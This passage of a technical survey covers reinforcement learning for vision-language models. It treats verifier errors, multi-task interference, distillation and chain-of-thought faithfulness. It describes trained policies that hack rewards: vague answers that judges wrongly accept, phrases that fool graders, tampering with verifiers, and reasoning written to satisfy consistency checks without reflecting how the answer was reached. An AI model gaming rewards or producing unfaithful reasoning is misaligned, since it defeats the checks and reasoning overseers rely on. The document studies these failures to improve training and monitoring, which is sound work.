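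The danger is greater when one habit earns a reward on many questions. Egashira and colleagues measured whether such a habit also tends to accompany correct answers. They averaged the advantages that a perfect verifier would give to responses containing a certain phrase, and called the result the conditional advantage.

In the triangle example, a correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and a wrong one gets −0.58. If a phrase appears in three wrong rollouts, its conditional advantage is −0.58. If two of the three are correct, it is about +0.96.

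The researchers then made the verifier accept any response that contained a chosen three-token phrase, and repeated the training with many different phrases. When a phrase was common at the start and had a negative conditional advantage, rewarding it tended to cause a collapse. Rewarding a phrase with a positive conditional advantage usually made accuracy level off early, even if the phrase was rare at first. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear during training and did no damage.

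A vague answer to a counting question never gives the exact count, so its conditional advantage can't be positive. It is probably also rare at first, so by this pattern it should have disappeared. It may have survived because the questions were hard. The models in the arithmetic experiment solved about a fifth of their problems from the start, so correct answers competed with the trick for reward. On a question that the policy never solves, there are no correct answers to compete with it. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar pattern in policies that could tamper with their own verifier: hacking succeeded most easily when rewards earned without hacking were scarce.

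Plesner and colleagues also trained Qwen3 8B with judge models in place of the tests, which is closer to Zhipu's situation. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 after 39 steps, then fell to 0.652 while the judge's reward kept rising. Both judges recognized more than 90% of correct answers, but the smaller one accepted more wrong ones. The researchers did only one run with each judge and didn't identify a specific trick the policy used.

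The evidence on noise therefore supports a narrower warning than Zhipu's. Training can often succeed despite occasional random mistakes by the verifier, but a verifier that consistently accepts one kind of wrong answer is much more dangerous, even if the policy rarely gives that kind of answer at first.

### Other causes of collapse

The GLM-V Team found that poor cold-start data, like a weak verifier, can destabilize training. Models whose fine-tuning examples included a lot of meaningless reasoning were severely unstable during reinforcement learning, and some collapsed. When the examples had milder faults, such as inconsistent formatting or repetition, training still worked, though less steadily.

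Cold-start data can also carry reward hacking from one run to the next. Zhipu and ByteDance both add responses from trained models to the fine-tuning data for a later round. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which 1.2% of the fine-tuning examples contained reward hacking, yet two of six models began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Selecting the examples with an accurate check instead of the training reward removed the problem.

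The team also tried to keep responses varied with an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading probability over more possible tokens. The policy began to write garbled text, and training eventually collapsed. Suppose the policy gives one token a probability of 99%. The entropy is about 0.06 if the other 1% goes to a single alternative, but about 0.17 if it is spread over 100,000 unsuitable tokens. The bonus is then about three times as large, which may explain the garbled text. With a 1% chance of an unsuitable token at each step, a response of 1,000 tokens would almost certainly contain some.

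Zhipu dropped the bonus and instead raised the upper clipping limit to keep responses varied. The higher limit lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster when they lead to a good answer.

Top-p sampling caused similar trouble. This setting restricts each choice to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, a top-p of 0.9 keeps the first three and excludes the fourth. The team found that lowering top-p, which some developers do to make rollouts steadier, increased the risk of garbled text later in training. Setting top-p to 1, which excludes nothing, prevented the garbled text.

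The team suspects that a lower top-p leaves rare tokens undertrained. If the policy never samples a token in some context, no verifier can reject a response for using it there. But the token's probability can still drift as the shared weights change, until the policy starts to use it. The team gives no figures for the entropy bonus or top-p, so the size of either effect is unknown.

The reward curve can help distinguish these failures. Garbled text should lower the reward because most verifiers reject it, whereas a hacked verifier raises it. The exception is a judge that accepts gibberish, as in one of Huang and colleagues' runs.

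### Testing and monitoring verifiers

The unit tests that the GLM-V Team recommends will catch common errors, but they can easily miss a rare trick if they use random samples of the policy's outputs. Zhu and Kang found no mistakes in 100 of their judge's verdicts, which still allows an error rate of up to 3% at 95% confidence. A trick that appears in one rollout in 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of showing up in a sample of 100, but it would appear about four times in a training round of 4,096 rollouts, the number ByteDance uses.

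The tests should therefore also include answers designed to fool the verifier, such as empty responses, ranges and lists of guesses. Rewording the policy's answers and scoring them again can expose other tricks. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the reward came from a model that grades individual reasoning steps. Rewording erased 43% of the policy's gain, because the policy had learned phrases that the grader scored highly.

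In a pilot run, the policy itself searches for ways to exploit the verifier. Zhipu runs a separate pilot in each domain, so it can also tell which verifier is at fault, which it could not do in its failed mixed run. Pilots have to be long enough, since one of 200 steps would have missed the vague answers that appeared after 500 iterations. Developers should also repeat them with a stronger starting model, which may find exploits that a weaker one missed.

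During the main run, the clearest warning is a reward that rises while accuracy on held-out questions does not. Developers need to track both for every domain, because a gain in one domain can hide a loss in another. They also need to check the held-out answers with a different verifier from the one used in training. Otherwise, answers that exploit a flaw in the training verifier will raise both scores.

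A gap between the two is a reason to read the accepted answers in that domain before deciding whether to stop. The gap doesn't always mean that the policy is getting worse, as the run with weak software tests in Gupta and Joshi's survey shows.

Without outside checks, a developer may not see the gap. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that information available during training generally isn't enough to detect which wrong answers a verifier accepts. They audit some of the responses for actual correctness and use the results to correct the updates. In their experiments, these partial audits reduced accepted errors and increased the share of correct answers.

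Occasional checks may not be enough once a harmful trick has taken hold. Egashira and colleagues replaced their faulty verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect verifier every ten steps largely fixed the runs in which accuracy had leveled off, but the runs that had collapsed without it still collapsed, only more slowly. They had to use it on every second step to prevent collapse, and even then the policy usually kept producing whatever triggered the error. If a developer notices the problem early, it is probably more efficient to repair the verifier and restart from a checkpoint saved before the trick appeared.

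## Why tasks interfere even when their rewards are sound

Tasks can interfere with each other even when every verifier is accurate. When Xiaomi trained MiMo-VL-7B on a mix of tasks, most skills improved, but the team had difficulty matching the results of separate reinforcement learning on each task. According to the *MiMo-VL Technical Report*, the interference was between reasoning tasks and perception tasks such as grounding and counting.

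The team mainly suspects response length. During training, reasoning tasks pushed the policy toward longer chains of thought, while grounding and counting pushed it toward shorter ones. The team also lists unequal difficulty and the risk of reward hacking as possible causes, but it hasn't settled on any of them.

### Uneven gains in MiMo-VL

The scores before and after reinforcement learning show how unevenly the mixed run worked:

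| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charades-STA | Finding events in videos | 38.5 | 50.0 |
| VibeEval | Open-ended questions about images | 47.2 | 54.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | Text-only knowledge and reasoning | 59.8 | 64.8 |
| CountBench | Counting objects | 87.0 | 90.4 |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad-level math and physics | 59.4 | 59.4 |
| ChartQA | Reading charts | 92.9 | 91.7 |
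| Video-MMMU | Learning from lecture videos | 53.1 | 43.3 |

Xiaomi published 49 such pairs of scores. The score rose in 34 pairs, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 3. Only the Video-MMMU score fell by more than 1.2 points.

These figures compare the mixed run with the starting model, not with separate runs, so they don't measure interference. Accuracy on CountBench rose by 3.4 points, but if training on counting alone would have raised it by 6, mixing tasks reduced the gain by 2.6 points. OlympiadBench might have stayed at 59.4 even if the model had trained only on math. Xiaomi doesn't report the scores of its separate runs, so the size of the interference is unknown.

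The fall of almost ten points on Video-MMMU may reflect the loss of a skill that training left out, more than conflict between trained tasks. The only video task that Xiaomi describes in this stage is finding when an event happens, which the policy answers with two timestamps. No verifier rewarded it for reasoning about a lecture. The token limit could also have contributed. Xiaomi allowed 16,384 tokens in total for video tests, and if that included the response, a policy that had learned to reason at greater length could have run out of tokens before finishing.

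### How opposite lengths could cause a conflict

After each reasoning step, the policy either continues or stops. A policy with a 2% chance of stopping each time takes 50 steps on average. If longer attempts at math problems succeed more often, GRPO gives them positive advantages, which lowers the chance of stopping. If shorter attempts at counting questions are more accurate, the updates from those questions raise that chance.

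Ideally, the policy would learn to stop with a probability of 1% at each step in math and 20% in counting, which would give average lengths of 100 and 5 steps. This is possible in principle because the policy's input shows which kind of question it is. But updates from both tasks change the same weights, so each can partly undo the other.

Zhipu's GLM-4.5V, which can answer with or without a chain of thought, provides some evidence that the two kinds of task need different lengths of reasoning. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* reports that reasoning raised the model's score on MathVision, a set of competition math problems with images, from 52.5 to 65.6. On the grounding test RefCOCO, the model scored 91.3 with reasoning and 91.5 without. A policy could therefore drop most of its reasoning on simple grounding questions and lose almost no reward. Reasoning helped a little on TreeBench, a harder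 grounding test, raising the score from 47.9 to 50.1.

The length of math responses is a less likely cause. Xiaomi's formula divides by the number of tokens in the group, so eight math rollouts of 5,000 tokens each have about the same total weight as eight counting rollouts of 200 tokens each.

Unequal difficulty could also cause trouble because tasks reach their best scores at different times. A developer can stop a separate run at its peak, but a mixed run has one stopping point for all tasks. The mixture can also drift toward grounding as training continues. A math question stops producing updates once the policy gets every rollout right. Grounding questions keep producing them even when all the predicted boxes are good, because the boxes almost never have exactly equal scores.

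### Zhipu's controlled comparison

The GLM-V Team tested whether domains help or hinder each other. It started five runs from the same fine-tuned version of GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking. Four runs used a single domain each, and the fifth mixed all four in the proportions of the model's real training. Each single-domain run used as many examples as that domain contributed to the mixture.

The team then measured the average gain in five areas: the four training domains and general image questions, for which no run had a matching training set.

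| Training data | Other areas where the team reports gains |
|---|---|
| Science and math | Grounding, GUI tasks, general questions |
| Text recognition and charts | Science and math, GUI tasks, general questions |
| Grounding | GUI tasks |
| GUI tasks | All other areas |

GUI tasks probably transferred so widely because operating an interface involves reading text, locating buttons and planning what to do next.

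Training on the mixture did better than any single-domain run in science and math, in text recognition and charts, and on general questions. It did not improve on single-domain training in grounding or GUI tasks. The GLM-V Team writes in its introduction that joint training brings greater improvements in each domain, but its results support this in only three of the five areas.

Equal data per domain also means the mixed run had more data in total. If each domain supplied 10,000 examples, the mixture had 40,000. The experiment therefore tests whether adding other domains helps when a domain's own data stays fixed. Mixing may not be the best use of a fixed amount of data, since a run with 40,000 math questions might have beaten the mixture at math.

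The extra data makes the results for grounding and GUI tasks more surprising. Training on GUI tasks alone markedly improved grounding, and vice versa, so a mixture containing both should have had an advantage. Something else in the mixture may have canceled that advantage, or both skills may already have been close to the limit of this training.

Both teams found that mixed training had trouble with grounding, but they differ on how common the problem is. Xiaomi reports that mixed training generally struggled to match separate runs, while Zhipu's mixture beat separate training in most areas. Zhipu also found that domains interfere less in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning.

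Differences in setup may explain much of the difference between Xiaomi's and Zhipu's results. Xiaomi doesn't report how much data its separate runs used, so tasks may have done better in those runs because they got more training there than in the mixture. Xiaomi's mixture also included counting and open-ended requests scored by reward models, while Zhipu's experiment included neither.

### Training specialists and combining them

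Xiaomi changed its approach for MiMo-V2-Flash, a text model with 309 billion parameters released in December 2025. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a "see-saw" effect, in which improving one skill makes others worse. To avoid it, Xiaomi trained specialist models separately and then taught a single model to imitate them, a method it calls multi-teacher on-policy distillation.

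The method has three stages. Xiaomi first fine-tunes a general model on examples of many tasks. It then makes several copies and trains each on one domain, such as math or coding, with rewards suited to that domain. In the last stage, the general model becomes the student. It writes its own response to each prompt, and the specialist for that domain, now the teacher, calculates how likely it would have been to write each token. The advantage of a token is

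log(teacher's probability / student's probability)

Suppose the student gave a token a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.6. The advantage is log 2, or about +0.69, so training makes the token more likely. If the student gave it 0.4 and the teacher only 0.1, the advantage is about −1.39.

This removes the need to balance different rewards in the final stage. IoU scores and verdicts on math answers have different spreads, but the teachers for both tasks supply the same kind of number. Unlike in GRPO, each token also gets its own advantage, so a mistake and its later correction can get different ones.

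A faulty verifier also does less damage, because it affects only one specialist. Xiaomi can retrain only that model, whereas the faulty verifiers in Zhipu's mixed run put every domain at risk. Distillation doesn't eliminate the conflict over length, though, because one student still has to learn to write briefly for some prompts and at length for others, even if a teacher now guides it at every token.

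Xiaomi still relies partly on rewards in the last stage. By default, it adds a weighted advantage based on the outcome of the whole response, so some of the balancing problem remains.

### How much mixing costs

In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared distillation with other ways of combining skills. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a text-only model, on math, instruction following and software engineering. Their score is 0 for the starting model and 1 for a model that matches the specialist in every domain.

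| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Distillation from specialists | 0.94 |
| One mixed reinforcement learning run | 0.88 |
| Adding the specialists' weight changes together | 0.86 |
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' responses | 0.82 |
| Reinforcement learning on one domain after another | 0.78 |
| Averaging the specialists' weights | 0.33 |

The mixed run provides the kind of measurement missing for MiMo-VL. With roughly as much training in each domain as the specialists had, its gains were about 12% smaller than theirs. The mixed run's higher learning rate and larger batches may explain part of this gap, but the result suggests that interference among these tasks was real and fairly mild.

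Training on one domain after another produced less even results. The model learned instruction following first and kept 98% of the specialist's gain. It learned math second and ended with only 57% of the math specialist's gain, partly because its math accuracy fell while it was learning software engineering.

Distillation's lead over mixed training is small. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, the distilled model solved 50.4% and the mixed model 48.8%, a difference of eight problems. Each model tried each problem only once. The mixed model did better on AIME 2025, a math competition, scoring 52.7% against 51.5%.

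In its final stage, distillation needed about 25,000 to 30,000 examples per domain to level off in instruction following and software engineering, while mixed training needed 150,000 to 180,000. The distillation figure excludes the training of the specialists, each of which trained on at least 150,000 responses.

### What can go wrong with distillation

A student that imitates its teachers can also learn their faults. If a specialist teacher has learned to give vague answers that its judge wrongly rewards, it will assign those answers a high probability, and distillation will train the student to do the same. Adding an outcome reward helps only if its verifier rejects those answers.

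A stronger teacher can also make the student worse. Ma and colleagues replaced their math specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model that was better at math. The student's accuracy on AIME 2026 started at 54.5%, and it rose to 65.3% with the original specialist but fell to 51.6% with the larger model.

The original specialist had started as a copy of the student, so their outputs were similar. The KL divergence between the larger model and the student was about five times as large as that between the original specialist and the student. The larger model assigned low probability to much of the student's output, so the student received mostly negative advantages and its responses became less varied.

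Another version of the method, which uses the teacher's 64 most likely tokens at each position, collapsed at around step 18 of training with the larger teacher, and accuracy on both AIME tests ended below 1%. In this experiment, the damage was mostly limited to math. Instruction following scores were 3 to 4 points lower than with the original specialist, and the software engineering score was slightly higher.

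A model may not learn everything its teachers can do, even when they are well matched to it. MiMo-V2-Flash matched or slightly exceeded its best teachers in math and competitive programming. But on BrowseComp, which tests finding information on the web, it improved only from 42.5 to 45.4, while its teacher scored 51.7. Its creative writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2. These results contradict Xiaomi's claim that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance across all domains. Ma and colleagues also report results for MiMo-V2-Flash but omit both tests.

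No teacher was better than the student at creative writing, so the student's decline in that skill was a side effect of learning others. Xiaomi's next model, MiMo-V2.5, addresses this risk by including a frozen copy of the student among the teachers, according to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026). The copy keeps the student close to its earlier behavior on prompts where the other teachers would push it toward unfamiliar behavior. The survey describes MiMo-V2.5 as the first publicly reported use of multi-teacher distillation on a natively multimodal model.

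The developer also has to choose a teacher for every prompt. Adding up several bars in a chart requires both accurate reading and arithmetic, and the chart and math specialists may assign higher probability to different responses. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that developers must decide how to weight the teachers and handle such conflicts. The choice gets harder with more teachers, and DeepSeek-V4 used more than ten.

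### A return to joint training

Xiaomi continued to use mixed reinforcement learning for *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), training on many tasks in one large run and using distillation afterward. Coding made up 68% of the run, visual design 13%, general tool use 12%, cybersecurity 4% and following information in the context 3%. The larger version's score on DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks, rose from 58.4 to 72.6 during the run, and scores for office automation and visual coding also improved.

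Average response length varied by a factor of 90 across 25 of Xiaomi's data sources. Without correction, tasks with quick responses would fill the training batches. Xiaomi's software therefore runs more rollouts at once for slower tasks, which keeps each source at its planned share. The length penalty also compares each successful response only with other successful responses to the same prompt, so short and long tasks aren't held to the same length target.

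The run shows that tasks of very different lengths can improve together, but not that Xiaomi has solved the problem it had with MiMo-VL. The run's domains don't include grounding or counting. Responses also generally grew longer as scores rose in coding, office automation and visual coding, so these tasks didn't call for opposite changes in length.

Xiaomi then used distillation for tasks that are hard to verify, such as scientific research and developing long games. Some of the teachers learned from written demonstrations instead of rewards. In a long task, a student that makes several mistakes can reach a situation that no demonstration covered, where the teacher's guidance may be poor. Xiaomi therefore gives the student the beginning of a demonstration and has it write only the next turn, which the teacher scores.

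Zhipu has extended joint training to more than 30 categories of tasks. *GLM-5V-Turbo* (2026) reports these gains over the fine-tuned model:

| Skill | Benchmark | Gain (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding charts | CharXiv | 7.7 |
| Locating objects in 3D | SUNRGBD | 7.7 |
| Using a computer | OSWorld | 4.9 |
| Locating described objects | RefCOCO | 4.8 |
| Science, math and logic | Four benchmarks | 1.8 |
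| Backend coding | CC-Backend | 0.2 |

Grounding and GUI tasks, which had gained nothing extra from the earlier mixture, improved considerably. But Zhipu gives no scores for separate runs, so these figures, like Xiaomi's for MiMo-VL, can't show whether specialists would have done better.

The GLM-5V-Turbo Team again found that domains interfere less in reinforcement learning than in fine-tuning. It also found that mixing tasks can steady the training of narrow ones, whose scores often swing when the policy trains on them alone. The team suggests that other tasks expose the policy to a wider range of strategies.

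However, the team also observed that skills left out of reinforcement learning sometimes got worse, especially those least related to the trained tasks. This qualifies the GLM-V Team's earlier finding that untrained skills held up quite well, and it fits the fall in MiMo-VL's score on Video-MMMU. A developer can't write a reliable reward for every skill, so the team recommends training on related tasks that are easier to score. For example, training a model to turn a picture of an interface into code in one response also helped with multi-turn coding tasks.

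## What rewards on the answer alone do to the reasoning

All four developers judge correctness from the final answer, so even a verifier that makes no errors gives a flawed chain of thought the same reward as a sound one if both reach the correct answer.

According to the *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report*, ByteDance removes the chain of thought before the reward model scores a response so that the policy can explore different ways of reasoning more freely. During the first round of reinforcement learning, the policy began writing phrases such as "let me look at the image again", although ByteDance hadn't labeled any fine-tuning examples of this habit. That fits the argument for leaving reasoning free, but the habit might also have appeared if ByteDance had left the chain of thought in.

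### Whether to punish a wrong step

According to *Kimi k1.5*, Moonshot trained without a critic partly because penalizing a wrong step might keep the policy from learning to recover from it.

Suppose the policy takes a sound step half the time and a wrong step the other half. It reaches the right answer 90% of the time after the sound step and 30% of the time after the wrong one, so its overall success rate is 60%. A perfect critic gives the wrong step an advantage of 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3.

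Moonshot instead subtracts the group's mean reward, which is about 0.6 here. A rollout with the wrong step gets +0.4 if the policy recovers and −0.6 if it doesn't. The average is 0.3 × 0.4 − 0.7 × 0.6 = −0.3, the same as with the critic. Rewarding only the answer therefore discourages the wrong step just as much on average, but with more noise.

A critic can also reward the model for recovering from an error. If noticing the error raises the chance of success from 30% to 90%, that step gets an advantage of +0.6. Seed1.5-VL learned to recheck images while training with a critic, so a critic doesn't necessarily prevent this kind of behavior. Real critics make errors, and leaving one out may still help, but Moonshot's argument doesn't show why.

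The argument works better against a fixed penalty for each wrong step. If a grader deducted 0.2 per mistake, a rollout that explored five dead ends before solving a hard problem would get a reward of 1 − 5 × 0.2 = 0. The policy would learn to avoid uncertain steps, even on problems that require some trial and error.

### When two mistakes cancel out

Moonshot's argument concerns mistakes that the policy corrects, but Zhipu's GLM-V Team points out that a policy can also reach the right answer without correcting its mistakes. The team found that reinforcement learning helped its models complete more tasks but didn't consistently improve their reasoning. Because the reward depends on the outcome, training can reinforce wrong or even hallucinated steps that happen to lead to a correct answer.

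Suppose a photograph shows seven cups, three of them red, and the question asks how many are not red. The correct answer is 4. In one rollout, the policy misses a cup behind a jug and counts six. It also mistakes a red cup in shadow for a brown one, so it counts only two red cups. It calculates 6 − 2 = 4 and gets the full reward. In another rollout, it counts all seven cups but makes the same color mistake, so it answers 5 and gets no reward, even though it made one fewer error.

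Whether training encourages the miscount depends on how common the color mistake is. Suppose the two mistakes are independent:

| How often the policy mistakes the color | Correct answers after counting seven cups | Correct answers after counting six cups |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 20% |
| 60% | 40% | 60% |

At 20%, training favors the accurate count, but at 60% it favors missing the hidden cup, because that error usually cancels the other one. Removing easily guessed questions wouldn't solve this, since the policy uses the image but misreads it.

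Several studies have found flawed reasoning behind correct answers. Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful GRPO*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on spatial questions with rewards for the answer and format. The trained model averaged 65.2% accuracy on seven benchmarks, one percentage point above the original model. But in about a quarter of its responses, the reasoning contradicted the answer, and over a quarter of the visual claims in its reasoning were inaccurate. In one response, the reasoning pointed to "lamp" but the final answer was "box".

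Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, also found that reasoning and answers disagreed more often as training raised accuracy. They then tested five existing reasoning models on five datasets, replacing the models' reasoning with a short, uninformative remark. Accuracy changed by less than 2.3 points in 23 of the 25 comparisons and rose by more than five points in the other two. On these tasks, the models mostly did about as well without their usual reasoning, so rewarding the answer may do little to keep that reasoning accurate.

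### Rewarding descriptions of the image

One remedy is to give the description of the image its own reward. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MIRL*, have the policy describe the image before reasoning about it. They then compare how likely each word of the description is with and without the image:

score = average of log(probability with the image / probability without it)

The reward is twice the score, which is limited to between 0 and 0.5, so the reward ranges from 0 to 1. If the image makes every token 28% more likely, the score is about 0.25 and the reward is about 0.5. The reward reaches its maximum when the tokens are about 65% more likely.

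The training software generates ten descriptions, selects the six with the highest scores and produces two complete responses from each. The description reward applies only to the description, and a separate reward depends on the final answer, so in the cup example a good description could earn credit even if the policy later made an arithmetic error.

| Reward | Average accuracy on six benchmarks |
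|---|---|
| Final answer only | 68.37% |
| Description only | 68.81% |
| Both, applied separately | 70.22% |

The gain did not extend to the two general vision benchmarks, where using both rewards gave 63.46% and rewarding only the answer gave 65.23%. Choosing descriptions at random instead of choosing the best ones reduced the overall average to 68.74%. The researchers trained only one seven-billion-parameter model, so it is unclear how well the method would work on others.

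The reward also measures how much a description depends on the image, which isn't the same as accuracy. A photograph of a kitchen might make the policy more likely to mention a kettle even if there isn't one, and mentioning it could then raise the reward.

### Rewarding reasoning that supports the answer

Another approach rewards agreement between the reasoning and the answer. *GRPO-CARE* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2025) uses a reference model, a slowly updated copy of the policy, to estimate how likely the answer is given the question, the video and the policy's reasoning. Among correct responses to the same question, the method gives a bonus to those whose answer has an estimated probability of at least the group average minus 0.01.

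Suppose three correct responses have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. The average is 0.7, so the first two get the bonus. With the suggested weight of 0.5, they each earn 1.5 for correctness and consistency, while the third earns 1. Wrong answers get no bonus, because otherwise the policy could earn it for reasoning that consistently supports a mistake.

The experiments tested whether models could predict a person's next action in a video. GPT-4.1 judged whether the reasoning supported the answer.

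| Training method | Accuracy on the hardest test | Reasoning supports the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer reward with a KL penalty | 46.7% | 57.9% |
| Answer reward without a KL penalty | 51.3% | 70.0% |
| Consistency bonus without a KL penalty | 53.4% | 82.4% |
| Reward for an answer regenerated from the reasoning | 49.4% | 86.4% |

Removing the KL penalty accounted for about half of the improvement in consistency and over two thirds of the improvement in accuracy. Zhipu and Xiaomi already train without one, so adding this bonus to their systems might help less than the overall improvement suggests. Regenerating the answer produced the most consistent reasoning but lower accuracy, which the researchers attribute to randomness in the regenerated answers.

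Consistency alone wouldn't catch the mistakes about the cups, because 6 − 2 does equal 4. Kancheti and colleagues therefore also reward accurate visual claims. A vision-language model judges each relevant sentence against the image, and a separate score measures how closely any boxes in the reasoning match the correct ones. The claim that there are six cups should then lower the reward, if the judge counts them correctly.

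Their method sets a minimum average for each kind of reasoning reward. Training increases a reward's weight when its batch average is below the minimum and decreases the weight when the average is above it. In their experiments, adding the rewards together made reasoning more consistent but reduced accuracy, while multiplying them reduced both consistency and accuracy. With the adjustable weights, contradictions fell from 24.5% to 1.7%, visual accuracy rose by 13%, and the final answers also improved. But the policy was trained on the same kinds of checks that were used to measure its reasoning, so some of the gain may come from writing in a way that satisfies those checks.

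*V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) breaks a reference response into individual claims and scores the policy's response separately for visual accuracy, consistency and instruction following. This also did better than rewarding only the answer, especially on questions requiring knowledge or careful use of the image.

### How the policy can exploit these rewards

Rewarding individual reasoning steps encourages the policy to write more of them. In *SophiaVL-R1*, Fan, Feng and colleagues (2025) warn that the policy could repeat valid steps or add meaningless ones. They therefore trained a three-billion-parameter model to score the reasoning as a whole for logic, consistency, errors, language and redundancy. A larger vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, scored the smaller model's 156,703 training examples.

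To limit this score's influence, its weight is gradually reduced to about 37% of the starting value by the end of training. The weight also falls for any question where wrong answers get higher average reasoning scores than correct ones. If the averages are 0.8 for wrong answers and 0.5 for correct ones, the weight is multiplied by e^(0.5 − 0.8), or about 0.74, so the unreliable reward still counts, but less.

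These safeguards made a large difference:

| Training method | MathVista | MMMU |
|---|---|---|
| Answer reward only | 69.9% | 58.0% |
| Reasoning reward without either safeguard | 67.4% | 56.7% |
| Reasoning reward with gradual reduction | 70.2% | 60.0% |
| Reasoning reward with both safeguards | 71.3% | 61.3% |

Rewarding the reasoning without safeguards led to worse scores on both benchmarks than not rewarding it. The researchers suspect that the policy overexploited the reasoning reward, though the scores alone aren't enough to confirm this.

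Other designs can be exploited in different ways. Kancheti and colleagues average the scores of sentences that make visual claims. If two of four claims are false, the average is 0.5. Adding six obvious true claims, such as the color of the table, would raise it to 0.8 without correcting either mistake. The policy could also avoid difficult claims, because the average excludes sentences without visual content.

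GRPO-CARE's bonus could encourage the policy to state the answer in its reasoning without justifying it, since that would make the final answer easier to predict. Chen and colleagues limit the benefit by capping the probability at 0.95, but reasoning that states the answer without justification could still receive the bonus.

### When the reasoning itself becomes a target

Rewarding the reasoning could also make it a less faithful record of how the model reached its answer. Zhao and colleagues distinguish reasoning that agrees with the answer from reasoning that reflects how the model produced that answer. Their tests, like the consistency rewards above, measure only agreement.

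Suppose the policy answers 4 because that is a common answer to questions about cups. If the reward depends only on the answer, the policy gains nothing by inventing a count. If a judge also rewards a convincing explanation, the policy could earn more by adding that there are seven cups and three are red. That explanation would be accurate and support the answer, but the policy might still have guessed the answer.

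Rewarding consistency could therefore remove a useful warning, because a contradiction between the reasoning and the answer at least shows the reader that something is wrong. The drop in contradictions from 24.5% to 1.7% could mean that the reasoning now guides the answer more often, or that the policy has learned to write a better explanation for an answer it reaches in another way.

Changing a model's written reasoning and checking whether its answer also changes gives some evidence of whether the answer depends on that reasoning. Zhao and colleagues started models' reasoning with a misleading statement and asked them to continue. Many still answered correctly, even though their written reasoning supported a different answer. The models that best resisted the misleading text also had the most mismatches between reasoning and answer. Resisting a false statement is useful, but in these cases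 the written reasoning was a poor guide to the answer.

Rewarding consistency during training brought reasoning and answers back into agreement. But when that reward was combined with examples containing misleading text, training risked collapsing into shortcuts, and the models didn't become reliably resistant to such text.

*Faithful-MR1* (2026) puts less direct pressure on the wording. It identifies the parts of a response that change when the image is masked, then rewards correct answers when the model attends more to the image at those points. This may encourage the model to use the image, but it can attend to the cups in a picture and still miscount them.

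Judging correctness from the answer doesn't keep all pressure off the reasoning, and the four designs differ in what else they reward or filter:

| Model | Pressure on the written reasoning |
|---|---|
| Kimi k1.5 | A length reward that counts reasoning tokens, and a possible penalty for repetition |
| Seed1.5-VL | A required thinking section, and filters that remove repetition and overthinking from later fine-tuning data |
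| MiMo-VL | No separate format reward, but unclear whether the reward models read the reasoning |
| GLM-4.1V and GLM-4.5V | Low rewards for extensive language mixing or repetition |

Penalties for repetition and mixed languages target surface features, so they create little direct incentive for the policy to invent an explanation. But Moonshot's length reward encourages the policy to leave out steps, and a step missing from the text may still influence the answer.

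The *MiMo-VL Technical Report* says Xiaomi filtered earlier training examples for clear, concise reasoning, but it doesn't specify whether the reward models later score the full response or only the answer. If they score the full response, the policy could raise its reward by making its reasoning more appealing. ByteDance avoids this direct incentive by removing the reasoning before scoring.
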